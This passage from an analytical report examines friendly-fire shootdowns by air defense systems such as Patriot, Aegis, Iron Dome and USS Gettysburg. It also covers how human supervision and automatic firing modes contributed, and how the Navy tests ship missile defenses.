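- share of Patriot's engagements that hit a friendly aircraft: 2 ÷ 11, or 18%

The two figures differ so much because there were about 4,600 friendly sorties for every Iraqi missile that Patriot engaged. The first also makes the system look safer than it was, since many of those aircraft never came near a battery. The second is more useful to an operator deciding whether to trust the computer when it reports a missile. It may still understate the computer's errors, because it counts only the false reports that led to a launch.

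### The British Tornado

Just before 3 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams died.

The battery had mistaken the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals and could have destroyed the battery's radar. Its rules of engagement allowed it to fire in self-defense. Caplin (2004), a British defense minister, told Parliament that the battery was following those rules when it fired on the jet.

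Caplin reported that the failure of the jet's IFF system had contributed to the accident. He also cited the "wide classification criteria" as a factor (quoted in The Register's *'System error' downed RAF Tornado*, 2004).

An invented rule shows how wide criteria can catch a jet. Suppose the computer labels a track as an anti-radiation missile if it is:

- flying faster than 200 m/s
- descending
- heading within 5° of the battery

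A missile diving at 800 m/s meets all three conditions. So does a jet descending at 230 m/s toward an air base, if the battery is close to its path. An IFF reply would normally mark the jet as friendly, but the Tornado's IFF system had failed. Raising the minimum speed to 400 m/s would exclude the jet, but it would also exclude any missile flying below that speed.

Unlike Aegis captains, Patriot crews in 2003 had little chance to rewrite a rule like this to fit the local enemy's missiles.

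Hawley does not say whether this battery was in automatic or semi-automatic mode. He writes that after the accident commanders found a way for Patriot to "remain in automatic engagement mode", which suggests that automatic was in common use. Either the crew failed to stop an automatic launch in time, or someone in semi-automatic mode approved a shot at the Tornado because the computer had labeled it a missile. Hawley thinks the crew did what the Army had trained them to do.

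### The US F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before the system fired. Batteries kept the computer in automatic mode but put their launchers in standby, so nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

On April 2, 2003, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion headquarters that controlled several batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer wanted only to prepare for a shot, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

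The missile was a PAC-3, which destroys its target by colliding with it and uses its own seeker in the last part of the flight. The seeker searched for the ballistic missile but found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot died. Hawley doubts the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged a jet.

Turning the fire inhibit key on an Aegis ship can launch a missile in the same way, but the officer at the key sits in the same room as the people who run the doctrine. In the Patriot battalion, an officer at headquarters controlled the launchers' readiness while the computers in the batteries were set to fire. That officer either didn't know the computers were set to fire or forgot under pressure.

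An Army board recommended a formal reprimand because the tactical director had not aborted the missile after launch. Hawley considers this unfair and accuses the board of hindsight bias, or judging the decision by what people learned later. His criticism has merit, but it applies better to the failure to abort than to the order itself, because a tactical director could reasonably be expected to know whether the batteries were in automatic.

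The two accidents had different causes, so a change that prevents one may do nothing about the other:

| Change | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| A working IFF system on the jet | Would probably have prevented it | Would not have helped, since the battery was not aiming at the jet |
| Narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles | Would probably have prevented it | Would not have helped, since the system reported a ballistic missile |
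| A second sensor to check the track | Might have helped, if it had followed the jet long enough to show that it was an aircraft | Would probably have prevented it, since there was no missile to find |
| Launchers in standby | Might have given the crew time to check | Already in use, and the order to end it caused the launch |
| Semi-automatic mode | Would have helped only if the operator had doubted the label | Would probably have prevented it, since the tactical director did not mean to fire |

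The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a classified report and published a short summary. According to SpaceNews, the board concluded in the summary that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets. The board also blamed poor identification systems and the failure to combine Patriot's data with those of other sensors. Each criticism matches at least one row of the table.

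### Training and unexamined trust

Hawley's main finding is that the Army switched Patriot to automatic without preparing people to supervise it. After the first Gulf War, the Army cut crew training and staffed the system with less experienced people. Much of the remaining training consisted of drills with known answers, and the Army taught crews to trust the system without question.

Supervising an automatic weapon is also hard because almost nothing happens for long periods. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, described it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In that minute, an operator has to work out what is happening and decide whether the computer is wrong. Hawley concludes that people are very poor at this, and that a weapon supervised by a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

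He had warned the Army about these problems in a 1992 paper, so he had a stake in showing that he was right. But a senior member of the Army's investigation told him the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003, and the Defense Science Board also thought operators should have done more.

He still supports automatic mode against a large ballistic missile attack, which would overwhelm people who had to approve every shot. He warns that operators can also trust the computer too little and hold it back when they need it. He thinks crews have to learn from experience when to trust the system, which takes practice on hard cases that are not in the manual.

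After Patriot shot down the F/A-18 in April, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot units in the field, immediately barred crews from firing without specific permission, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for crews to ask for permission, so the rule left Patriot of little use against the threat it had handled best. The coalition was lucky that Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop.

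The Army later made more targeted changes. It added another check to the decision to fire, and it now teaches crews to question the computer's labels. But according to Hawley, as of 2017 training time had not grown much, soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became experts, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events didn't follow the script.

### Iron Dome's launches at gunfire and at an Israeli drone

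In March 2018, Iron Dome launched interceptors at machine-gun bullets fired from Gaza. According to Ahronheim, the Israeli military had made the system very sensitive and did not consider the launches a malfunction. A bullet, like an unguided rocket, can meet the conditions for interception if the system is sensitive enough to track it and its predicted impact point is inside a defended area.

A person may well have approved the launches. The computer had presumably labeled the bullets as rockets, and Haimovich's forces had five seconds to decide, which left very little time to establish that the label was wrong.

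The launches wasted interceptors but did little other harm. Lower sensitivity would make another false launch less likely, but the system would miss some small rockets or detect them later. High sensitivity is therefore defensible on a tense day if the battery has interceptors to spare and no friendly aircraft are nearby.

In May 2021, during fighting in Gaza, Iron Dome reportedly shot down an Israeli drone. The battery's engagement mode, the drone's IFF status and the crew's part in the decision are unclear. A friendly drone returning from Gaza comes from the same direction as an attacking one and may fly at a similar speed, so its movement alone would not identify it as friendly. The computer can plan around friendly aircraft only if it has their positions. Sharing drone flight plans with the batteries would be an obvious remedy, but it is less reliable in wartime, when plans change quickly.

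### Sorting the accidents

Most of these weapons fired at an object that met the rule for engagement but should not have been a target. El Paso's gun fired at the right target, but another ship was where the rounds could hit it. The F/A-18 was shot down because the sensor data were false.

| Accident | Mode | Type of error | Most useful safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Paso, 1989 | Probably automatic | Right target, dangerous place | Keeping other ships out of the line of fire |
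| Jarrett, 1991 | Automatic | Wrong object met the rule, with a friendly ship behind it | A blocked sector around the friendly ship |
| Yugiri, 1996 | Unclear; fired after an officer's order | Wrong object met the rule | Confirming that the jet has passed before releasing the gun |
| Tornado, 2003 | Unclear | Wrong object met the rule, and its IFF had failed | Criteria that fit the local threat |
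| F/A-18, 2003 | Automatic | False sensor data | A second sensor, and a headquarters that knows each battery's mode |
| Iron Dome, 2018 | Unclear; a person may have approved | Wrong object met the rule | Lower sensitivity when the threat allows it |
| Iron Dome, 2021 | Unknown | Probably a wrong object that met the rule | Sharing the positions of friendly drones |

Better identification would help most in cases where a system fired at the wrong object. It would not have protected Iwo Jima, because El Paso's gun had identified its target correctly. A blocked sector protects a friendly ship however the gun has classified its target, but it is much harder to set one around a jet moving at 200 m/s.

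Only Jarrett's burst and the launch that downed the F/A-18 are firmly documented as automatic fire, and a person's order made that launch possible. On Yugiri, and possibly in the Tornado and gunfire cases, a person let the shot go ahead after the computer had tracked the target. The accidents are therefore weaker evidence against automatic modes than their number suggests.

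## What happened when people made the firing decision and were wrong?

In 1988 the captain of the cruiser USS Vincennes decided to fire at an airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer held correct data about the airliner, but the crew misreported it. In 2024 the captain of the cruiser USS Gettysburg decided to fire at two US Navy jets and destroyed one of them. Because of faulty equipment, both the crew and the ship's computer lacked information that would have identified the jets as friendly.

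### USS Vincennes, July 3, 1988

Vincennes, an Aegis ship, was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US military's investigation. His report, in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1988), compares the crew's testimony with Aegis tapes that recorded the system's tracks and many of the crew's button presses.

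The airliner left at 10:17 a.m. local time from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian military jets also used. Aegis detected it 87 km from the ship. Within three minutes, an operator reported that the aircraft had sent a military IFF code, one that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. At 10:21 the Vincennes crew told the task force commander that they would fire at 20 nautical miles (37 km) unless the jet turned away. He agreed, but told them to warn the aircraft first. At about the same time, an officer on Vincennes jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight. Captain Will Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgment.

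Rogers held fire when the aircraft passed 37 km. At about 28 km, an operator began to report that it was losing altitude. Rogers turned the firing key at 10:24:05. The first of two missiles launched 17 seconds later and hit the airliner after another 21 seconds, 15 km from the ship.

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iraq had hit Stark the year before, intelligence reports warned of trouble over the July 4 weekend, and Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. Iranian fighters had taken off during a sea battle in April. But the investigation lists ten civilian flights scheduled from the airfield that day, compared with about one F-14 patrol a day over the previous week. Going by departures alone, an unidentified aircraft was far more likely to be an airliner than an F-14. An operator checked the civilian timetable, but Flight 655 was 27 minutes late.

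### What did Aegis record, and what did the crew report?

The table compares the recorded data at about the time of launch with what the crew believed or reported.

| | Aegis data | Crew's account |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 12,950 feet and climbing | Descending; the ship later reported 7,800 feet |
| Speed | 385 knots | Increasing; the ship later reported 445 knots |
| IFF reply | Mode III, which civilian and military aircraft both use | Also Mode II, a military reply |
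| Position | Inside the air corridor, about 3.4 nautical miles from its center line | Away from the center line and apparently moving into position to attack |

The IFF error came from a separate unit that listens for replies from a set distance, which the operator has to adjust by hand as the target moves. He left it set to the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, and the unit probably picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. The weather was carrying radio signals unusually far that day. Aegis never attached a Mode II reply to the airliner's track.

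The altitude error is harder to explain, because the operator who reported the descent had a console that would have shown the aircraft climbing. Fogarty suggests that he may have read out the range and listeners took it for altitude, or that he mixed up the two numbers. The 7,800-foot figure was real, but it dates from about half a minute after the missile hit, when the airliner was falling.

Navy medical experts offered another explanation, "scenario fulfillment". Once the operator was convinced he was tracking an F-14, he may have unconsciously interpreted the data to fit that belief. Three other sailors also believed the aircraft was descending, though they may have got the idea from him.

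The large screen in front of Rogers did not display altitude, so he could not check it there. His air defense adviser could have checked it on his own console but passed on the report without looking. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, wrote that this last report may have been pivotal.

The airliner's failure to answer the ship's radio warnings also counted against it, but this was weak evidence. The crew sent some warnings on a military frequency that airliners were not expected to answer. It sent others on the civilian emergency frequency, but Fogarty found that their wording left unclear which aircraft the ship was calling. He also thought the pilot was probably too busy after takeoff to monitor that frequency. If airline pilots in that position failed to answer half the time and attackers never answered, silence would only double the odds of an attack.

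The frigate USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain judged that the aircraft was not a threat, and two of his sailors recalled identifying it as a commercial flight. His decision was easier than Rogers's because the aircraft was not heading for his ship and he was not in a gunfight.

### Who fired the missiles?

The tapes contradict some critics' early suspicion, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Report to Show Human Error in Downing of Airbus, ABC Says*, that Aegis had malfunctioned. They also contradict the common claim that the system fired on its own.

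After Rogers decided to fire, at least three people had to act:

1. Rogers turned the key.
2. Three seconds later, the officer coordinating the ship's air defense selected the Standard missile. He had already pressed "engage" four times, while the computer kept prompting him to choose a weapon.
3. The missile system supervisor asked him to confirm the order aloud, then pressed "firing authorize" at 10:24:19. The first missile launched three seconds later.

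In the two minutes before the key turned, the supervisor also pressed a button more than 20 times to request a radar to guide the missiles. Nothing happened, because the coordinator had not finished authorizing it. An automatic engagement would not have needed these button presses.

A sailor labeled the airliner "unknown, assumed enemy" by hand, following a standing order that covered every aircraft coming from Iran. The ship also had an automatic rule that could label tracks as "assumed enemy", but it applied only to objects flying at 1,150 knots or more, about three times the airliner's speed. Crist later directed his staff to correct the standing order.

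The first entry in the investigation's list of active doctrine appears to be blacked out, so a weapons rule may also have been active, but if so, it did not launch these missiles. One of the ship's two Phalanx guns was in automatic mode, but the crew had set it to hold fire, and the airliner never came close to its range.

The recorded times also give a rough check on the earlier Aegis examples, which assume a missile speed of 900 m/s. This missile covered 15 km in 21 seconds, an average of about 700 m/s. For a missile like this one, the examples therefore place the first intercept somewhat too far from the ship.

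### Would the computer have made a better decision?

Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the track data in Aegis's Command and Decision computer. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was less sure that the errors mattered. He argued that even without the F-14 report, Rogers would have faced a silent aircraft from a military airfield closing on his ship during a battle. He added that an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet could still attack.

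Crowe is right that the correct data did not prove the aircraft harmless, but they did not show an attack either. Rogers had already waited past the distance at which he had planned to fire. A correct report that the aircraft was still climbing might have persuaded him to wait longer, though he believed his missiles became less effective inside ten miles.

The data also cast doubt on another of the crew's reasons for firing. The crew believed that the aircraft was coming straight at them on a constant bearing, but the recorded bearing changed from 25° when Aegis first detected it to 1° when the missile hit. When the missile launched, the aircraft was 18.5 km away and its course was about 21° off the direct line to the ship. By the formula used earlier for Phalanx:

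passing distance = 18.5 km × sin(21°) = 6.6 km

Comparing the two positions with the center line of the air corridor gives a distance of about 4 km. Both figures ignore the ship's movement, and neither rules out an attack, since Iran had missiles that aircraft could launch from up to 24 km away. But the airliner was not on course to fly over the ship.

Whether an automatic mode would have fired depends on the rule. The system would have held fire under the invented rule in the Aegis example, because the airliner was too high and would have passed too far away. It would have shot the airliner down under a rule to engage every "assumed enemy" aircraft within 20 km. The standing order would have made such a rule dangerous to any airliner from Iran, however well the computer tracked it.

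### The verdict on the crew

Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently given the information he had, and that nobody in the Navy was culpable. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that the Pentagon cleared the captain and crew but faulted one officer for not adequately checking what he told Rogers. The Secretary of Defense ordered the withdrawal of an administrative censure that Crist had reported, according to a memo in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

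Crowe repeated the crew's errors to the public when he first announced that the aircraft was diving, was flying at more than 500 miles an hour and was outside its normal corridor. All three statements were wrong, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* explains. Crowe later recommended studying a way to show on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

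### USS Gettysburg, December 22, 2024

Gettysburg was responsible for defending the carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts against air attack in the Red Sea. On the night of the accident, Truman's jets attacked Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis answered with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles earlier than the crew expected.

IFF and Link 16 should have helped Gettysburg's crew recognize the returning jets. Link 16 is a radio network through which ships and aircraft share data, including their own positions and identities. Both systems had been failing for weeks, but the watch team believed they were working. According to TWZ, sailors described outdated IFF information, missing replies from the secure military mode, and replies that the system failed to match with the ship's shared radar tracks.

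The table follows the account in Marine Corps Times, with times in UTC. It was already December 22 in the Red Sea when the missiles launched.

| Time on December 21 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 5 p.m. | Truman launches its strikes. |
| About 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. | Link 16 is down. |
| During the evening | Commanders reassign some strike jets to defend the ships. Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, is surprised and calls his superiors to object. |
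| Before 11:25 | The jets return to the carrier, and some radio messages go unacknowledged. Watchstanders on Gettysburg believe that all friendly aircraft have landed. They have labeled two F/A-18s "unknown". |
| 11:25 to 11:26 | Gettysburg fires an SM-2 missile at each of the two jets. The first crew ejects just before the missile destroys the aircraft. The second missile passes one or two plane lengths behind its target. |
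| From 11:25 | The strike group's lawyer sees signs that a supposed cruise missile is friendly. A voice on the radio says, "Stop shooting at us." |
| Until almost 11:30 | The strike group's battle watch captain, the officer monitoring the fight for its commander, gives no order to cease fire. |

Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it. It isn't clear what stopped them.

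The battle watch captain could hardly have saved the first jet. Saving the second would have required a cease-fire order within about a minute of the first report. The rest of the five-minute delay put the third jet and any others nearby at risk. An order might not have been enough, because TWZ reports that Gettysburg's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

The aircrews had little time to protect themselves. The first crew watched the launch and assumed the missile was aimed at a drone. By the time the missile turned toward them, they saw no option but to eject. The second crew used their afterburners and waited, and the missile's motor burned out before it reached them.

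### Why did the crew believe the jets were missiles?

The equipment was faulty, and Gettysburg had operated with the other ships in the group it was defending on only seven of the 45 days before the accident. According to TWZ, it took no part in planning the strikes. Marine Corps Times reports that the group's air defense commander never fully approved the plan for defending the group during the strikes, and that the plan did not reach every unit involved.

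Other sources of information failed at the same time. A radar aircraft overhead had a fault, and Gettysburg had only just restored its own radar to full coverage after a helicopter landing. Station HYPO's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* says that the Cooperative Engagement Capability, the ships' shared radar network, was also down, and that a working network would have prevented the accident. The second claim is probably too confident. A better track would have shown the jets' movement more clearly, but the crew would still have had to identify them.

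The investigators found Hodges's decision "neither responsible nor prudent". They concluded that he had lost track of what was happening and that his team could not help him recover. They also found that people at several levels could have prevented the accident. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted that he had failed to assess the combined effect of the group's equipment and training problems. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists the causes as poor joint training and a lack of cohesion and "forceful backup", meaning that sailors did not challenge the mistake strongly enough.

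The investigators judged Hodges more strictly than Fogarty had judged Rogers. They considered all the information available to Hodges, including what he could have learned about the faulty equipment, while Fogarty mainly considered what Rogers had heard from his crew. Rogers might also have failed the stricter standard, because the correct altitude was on consoles a few steps away.

Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Marine Corps Times says the Navy relieved him, while Station HYPO says he left in an ordinary change of command and was not fired. The Navy has not published any punishments.

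A senior officer told TWZ that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the accident. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that officials considered the accident preventable even under constant attack.

The published accounts of the 152-page investigation attribute the decision to fire to the captain, but they don't identify the doctrine that was active. The Navy blacked out many of the investigation's conclusions.

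### Kuwait, March 2026

On March 2, 2026, local time, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E jets during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", according to Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*. That phrase could suggest a ground-based missile battery, possibly an automatic one.

Later reporting points to a pilot instead. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources, says that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot mistook the American jets for enemy aircraft and fired three missiles. Kuwaiti forces were on high alert because of Iranian drones and declared the jets hostile when they appeared on radar. Central Command declined to comment further.

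If this account is right, a person fired each missile. It is less clear who made the original mistake. A controller may have told the pilot that the jets were hostile, or the pilot may have decided that himself. Either way, he could have reconsidered before each of the three shots, but as far as is known, he received no new information about who was flying the jets.

### When a person and a computer share false data

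A person who approves a shot protects a friendly aircraft only if they can notice that the computer is wrong. This is difficult if both depend on the same faulty information. Let s be the share of the computer's mistakes that come from false data the person also believes. Assume that the person catches none of those mistakes, and catches a share c of the others. Then:

share of the computer's mistakes that the person catches = (1 − s) × c

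If c is 90%, the result is:

| Share of mistakes from shared false data | Mistakes the person catches |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 9% |

Better training may raise c, but no value of c helps with a mistake that the person has no means of noticing.

Gettysburg shows how a hidden fault can mislead careful reasoning. Suppose that 20 friendly aircraft approach the ship for every missile, and that missiles never send a friendly reply. When a track sends no reply:

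odds that it is a missile = (1 ÷ 20) × (1 ÷ chance that a friendly aircraft's reply is missing)

If the crew believes that 1% of IFF replies go missing, it will put the odds at 5 to 1 in favor of a missile, a probability of 83%. If half of the replies are actually going missing, the odds are 10 to 1 against, a probability of 9%. An officer who trusts the equipment will get the wrong probability even if the reasoning is correct, and so will a computer programmed with the 1% figure.

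A person can use information the computer lacks, such as whether friendly jets are still in the air. On Gettysburg, the belief that every aircraft had landed was also wrong, and it made an unidentified track look even more like a missile. A captain who knew that IFF was failing could have required a radio check before firing, while an automatic rule would have kept treating a missing reply as evidence of a hostile track unless someone changed the rule.

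Vincennes does not fit this pattern, because people there added errors to good data. The airliner's Aegis track never contained the false Mode II reply or the false descent. The 2003 Patriot shootdown of a US F/A-18 was closer to the opposite case, because the system produced the false track.

The most useful checks came from people who did not share the crew's assumptions. One officer on Vincennes suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and a lawyer noticed the friendly tracks on the night Gettysburg fired, but neither stopped the first shot. An independent observer therefore also needs a quick way to give a hold-fire order that the crew must obey.

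### How many decisions were correct?

These cases cannot show whether people or automatic modes make fewer mistakes, because nobody has published how often each made the right choice. A correct decision to hold fire usually leaves no public record. In the month before the Vincennes shootdown, US ships in the region challenged aircraft 150 times, and none of those challenges appears to have ended in a mistaken shootdown. Crews must also have let many other aircraft pass without a challenge.

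A count of destroyed aircraft also leaves out wrong decisions to fire that were harmless only because the shots missed. Gettysburg's second missile missed its target. In February 2024, the German frigate Hessen fired at a US MQ-9 drone and missed.

Even if we knew how many shots people had approved, the error rate would be very uncertain. Suppose people had approved 200 shots in the Red Sea and only Gettysburg's two were mistakes. The observed error rate would be 1%, but with so few mistakes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.6%. The real range is wider because the two shots had the same cause and are not independent.

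A comparison would also have to account for when captains use each mode. Suppose both modes wrongly fire at one in 1,000 friendly aircraft. If captains use the automatic mode when two friendly aircraft pass each hour, and human approval when 20 pass, human approval will produce ten times as many mistakes per hour with the same error rate. A fair test would compare the two modes under similar traffic and threats, and would also count the attackers each mode let through.

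## What have live-fire tests and simulations shown?

Testers on a range know which objects are attackers, so they can count how many a defense stopped and how many it let through. But the public record doesn't show how likely a US ship is to stop a large raid, because some results are classified and the Navy has not run all the tests.

### Drones, an empty ship and a computer model

Most of the attackers in these tests are subsonic drones. One is the BQM-74E, a jet-powered target about 13 feet long that flies at up to 515 knots (265 m/s), according to a Navy report quoted in the Navy Matters blog post *Chancellorsville Drone Strike Accident* (2019). The ship shoots at the drone in a live-fire exercise, but in a tracking exercise the crew only follows it, and the drone turns away before it reaches the ship.

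Supersonic targets are scarcer. Dmitry Filipoff, in *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4*, reports that the Navy launched fewer than 50 targets capable of supersonic sea-skimming flight in the ten years after a new model became available in 2005. He also cites an admiral's claim that ships based on the East Coast went almost 13 years, until 2016, without shooting down a supersonic target. He was writing in about 2018, and the rate may have risen since. The scarcity matters because the case for automatic fire is strongest against fast missiles, and tests with slow drones provide little evidence of how the systems would perform against them.

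Safety rules also keep crewed ships out of realistic close-range tests. At those distances, targets and debris "pose an unacceptable risk to personnel," according to a report by DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, quoted in Defense Daily. The Navy instead uses the Self-Defense Test Ship, which it can operate remotely with nobody aboard. Shephard Media's *Ford-class integrated combat system tested* describes a test off California in which this ship carried the combat system of the carrier USS Gerald R. Ford and engaged two drones standing in for anti-ship missiles.

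Tests on an uncrewed ship can show how the weapons behave at close range, but not how a crew supervises them. DOT&E does not consider such a ship adequate for judging a combat system's suitability, which includes whether the system is reliable enough for service at sea.

A raid of eight missiles would be costly and hard to stage even against an uncrewed ship, so the Navy simulates large raids on computers. A typical model takes detection distance, reaction time and missile accuracy as inputs, simulates the raid many times with random variation, and counts how often the ship stops every missile. Testers compare the model with live firings before they rely on it. DOT&E warned, in the report quoted by Defense Daily, that the Navy could not gather enough live data to make this comparison for its newest destroyers unless it put Aegis and the new radar on an uncrewed ship.

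Small errors in a model grow with the size of the raid. If the model gives the ship a 95% chance of stopping each missile in a raid of eight and the true figure is 85%, it will predict a 66% chance of stopping them all when the real chance is 27%.

### The chance of stopping every missile

The Navy judges a ship's defenses by the probability of raid annihilation, the chance that they stop every missile in a raid. This measure has also influenced how engineers design the systems. Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey (2001) argue in *Integrated Ship Defense* that ships need open, distributed combat systems to reach the required probability.

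If the ship has the same independent chance of stopping each missile, its chance of stopping the whole raid is that figure raised to the power of the number of missiles, as in Bath's formula for layered defenses. At 90% per missile, the ship has a 66% chance of stopping all the missiles in a raid of four and a 43% chance in a raid of eight. To have a 90% chance of stopping all eight, it would need a nearly 99% chance against each.

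The outcomes against each missile in a raid are probably not independent, for two reasons that have opposite effects on the chance of stopping them all. Missiles that arrive together compete for the same radars, launchers and attention, so the later ones may be harder to stop. The same weather and equipment faults also affect every engagement, so the ship tends to do well against all the missiles or badly against all of them. The table illustrates both effects with invented figures.

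| Assumption | Stops all of 4 | Stops all of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% against each missile, independently | 66% | 43% |
| 90% against the first four, 60% against the rest | 66% | 9% |
| 94.4% on nine days in ten, 50% on the tenth (average 90%) | 72% | 57% |
| The same ship, on the tenth day only | 6% | 0.4% |

Shared faults improve the average result here, but the average doesn't show that on a bad day the ship is almost certain to be hit. A test program that happened to run only on good days would miss this.

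Live firings alone are too few to establish a defense's chance of stopping each missile. If it stops ten test missiles out of ten, that chance could plausibly be as low as 74%, and at 74% it would stop eight out of eight only 9% of the time. The ship would need 29 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that the chance is at least 90%. That is more than half the supersonic sea-skimming targets the Navy launched in the decade Filipoff describes.

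### What the test office has published on Aegis

DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program*, a chapter of the office's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), reports that testing "continues to demonstrate hardware reliability and software stability concerns" with the Aegis display system and the SPY-1 radar. It calls one recent software version, Baseline 9.2.3, "not currently operationally suitable" because of low reliability and availability. DOT&E's assessment of how well that version would perform in combat is classified.

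The chapter does not discuss doctrine statements or automatic fire, but both faults matter to them because the crew supervises Auto-Special through the displays, and a rule cannot act on a missile that the radar has lost. DOT&E does not publish the failure rates. If a display failed on average once in 100 hours, it would have about a 10% chance of failing during a 10-hour attack like the one on October 19, 2023.

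In March 2025 the Navy tested an older version of Aegis on the cruiser USS Chosin. Tracking exercises, including some with the destroyer USS Mustin over the ships' shared radar network, revealed problems with both Aegis and the network. Mechanical and electrical trouble on Chosin then cut the test short. The two-ship exercise is a useful model for future tests because some faults appear only when ships exchange data.

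The Navy took delivery of the first destroyer with Baseline 10, the newest version of Aegis, in June 2023. DOT&E still has too little data to judge Baseline 10's effectiveness, suitability or resistance to cyberattack, and expects testing to finish in fiscal 2028. The Navy expects to validate the computer model for the system in the same year.

### Carriers, amphibious ships and their close-in weapons

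Evaluating a ship's missile defenses can take years, as it did for USS America, an amphibious ship with the Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS). In 2013 DOT&E judged that the ship was unlikely to meet its raid requirement against every class of anti-ship missile. In April 2016 the Navy fired missiles from the test ship, which used the same kind of combat system. DOT&E's *Ship Self-Defense (LHA(6))* reported some capability against older missiles but said performance against newer ones would remain undetermined until the Navy ran its raid model. According to DOT&E, those runs began in March 2017, and tests had by then also found weaknesses in training and in how the parts of the system worked together.

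Testing of the version on USS Gerald R. Ford has also been limited. DOT&E's *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS) Mk 2 Integrated Combat Systems* reports that in fiscal 2022 the Navy tested how well the system tracked small boats and drones but did not test it against anti-ship cruise missiles. In April 2023 DOT&E issued a classified report on the system's performance shortfalls, before what it calls the carrier's initial deployment. DOT&E says the Navy plans to start operational tests of the next software, Baseline 12, on the test ship in fiscal 2027.

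The Navy has at least once postponed firings over "initial concerns about possible poor performance", according to DOT&E. The missile and gun tests, planned for June 2016, were of the SSDS version for older amphibious ships, and the Navy wanted to predict the outcome in detail first. That is a reasonable way to avoid wasting expensive targets, but it is most useful to find weaknesses before ships deploy, and five of the six planned scenarios slipped to fiscal 2019 or later.

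DOT&E mostly reports on Phalanx, the Rolling Airframe Missile and SeaRAM as parts of a ship's whole defense, so its public findings do not show how well each works on its own in automatic mode. Its fiscal 2022 report on the wider test program states that the Navy had not finished tests planned in 2008 for Littoral Combat Ships, some of which carry SeaRAM. DOT&E and the Navy had also not agreed on the resources needed for the next round of tests.

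### The drone that hit USS Chancellorsville

On November 16, 2013, a BQM-74 drone hit the Aegis cruiser USS Chancellorsville off Point Mugu, California. The ship was in trials to qualify a new combat system for service, according to *Target Drone Crashes Into Navy Cruiser* (2013). The drone had no warhead, but it tore a three-foot hole in the hull and set fire to the main computer room. Two sailors suffered burns, and Navy Times (2015) reported more than $30 million in damage. In 1983, another target drone hit the frigate USS Antrim and killed a civilian.

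USNI News (2014) published the Navy's investigation, dated March 28, 2014. During the test, a tracking exercise, controllers ashore flew the drone straight at the ship and then ordered it to turn away, but it did not respond. NBC 7 San Diego's *Human Error Contributed to Drone Crash Into Navy Ship* reports that the controllers knew their equipment had malfunctioned several times that day and had not told the ship's crew. The test conductor announced a "rogue drone" 17 seconds after the drone hit the ship.

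Readers of Navy Matters quote a passage from the investigation that describes an earlier warning from the ship's Phalanx gun. Its operator received a "recommend fire" alert and called it out in the combat information center, but did not repeat it over the internal communications net. Only the air warfare coordinator, the tactical action officer and the captain could authorize the shot. The coordinator heard the call and did nothing. The alert suggests that the gun was in manual mode.

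The published accounts don't give the time the crew had to respond, but the drone's top speed allows an estimate. If the alert came at 3.6 km, where an older Phalanx opens fire, the drone took about 8 seconds to come within effective range (1.5 km) and another 6 seconds to hit the ship. In those first 8 seconds, the operator had to report the alert, one of the three officers had to decide, and the order had to get back to the operator. A crew that has rehearsed this can do it in that time. The "rogue drone" call would have had to come about half a minute earlier to reach the ship before the alert did.

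This crew had not rehearsed it, and three other things encouraged them to wait:

- **The script:** It included no step for firing Phalanx at the drone, and no procedure for checking whether the drone had failed to turn.
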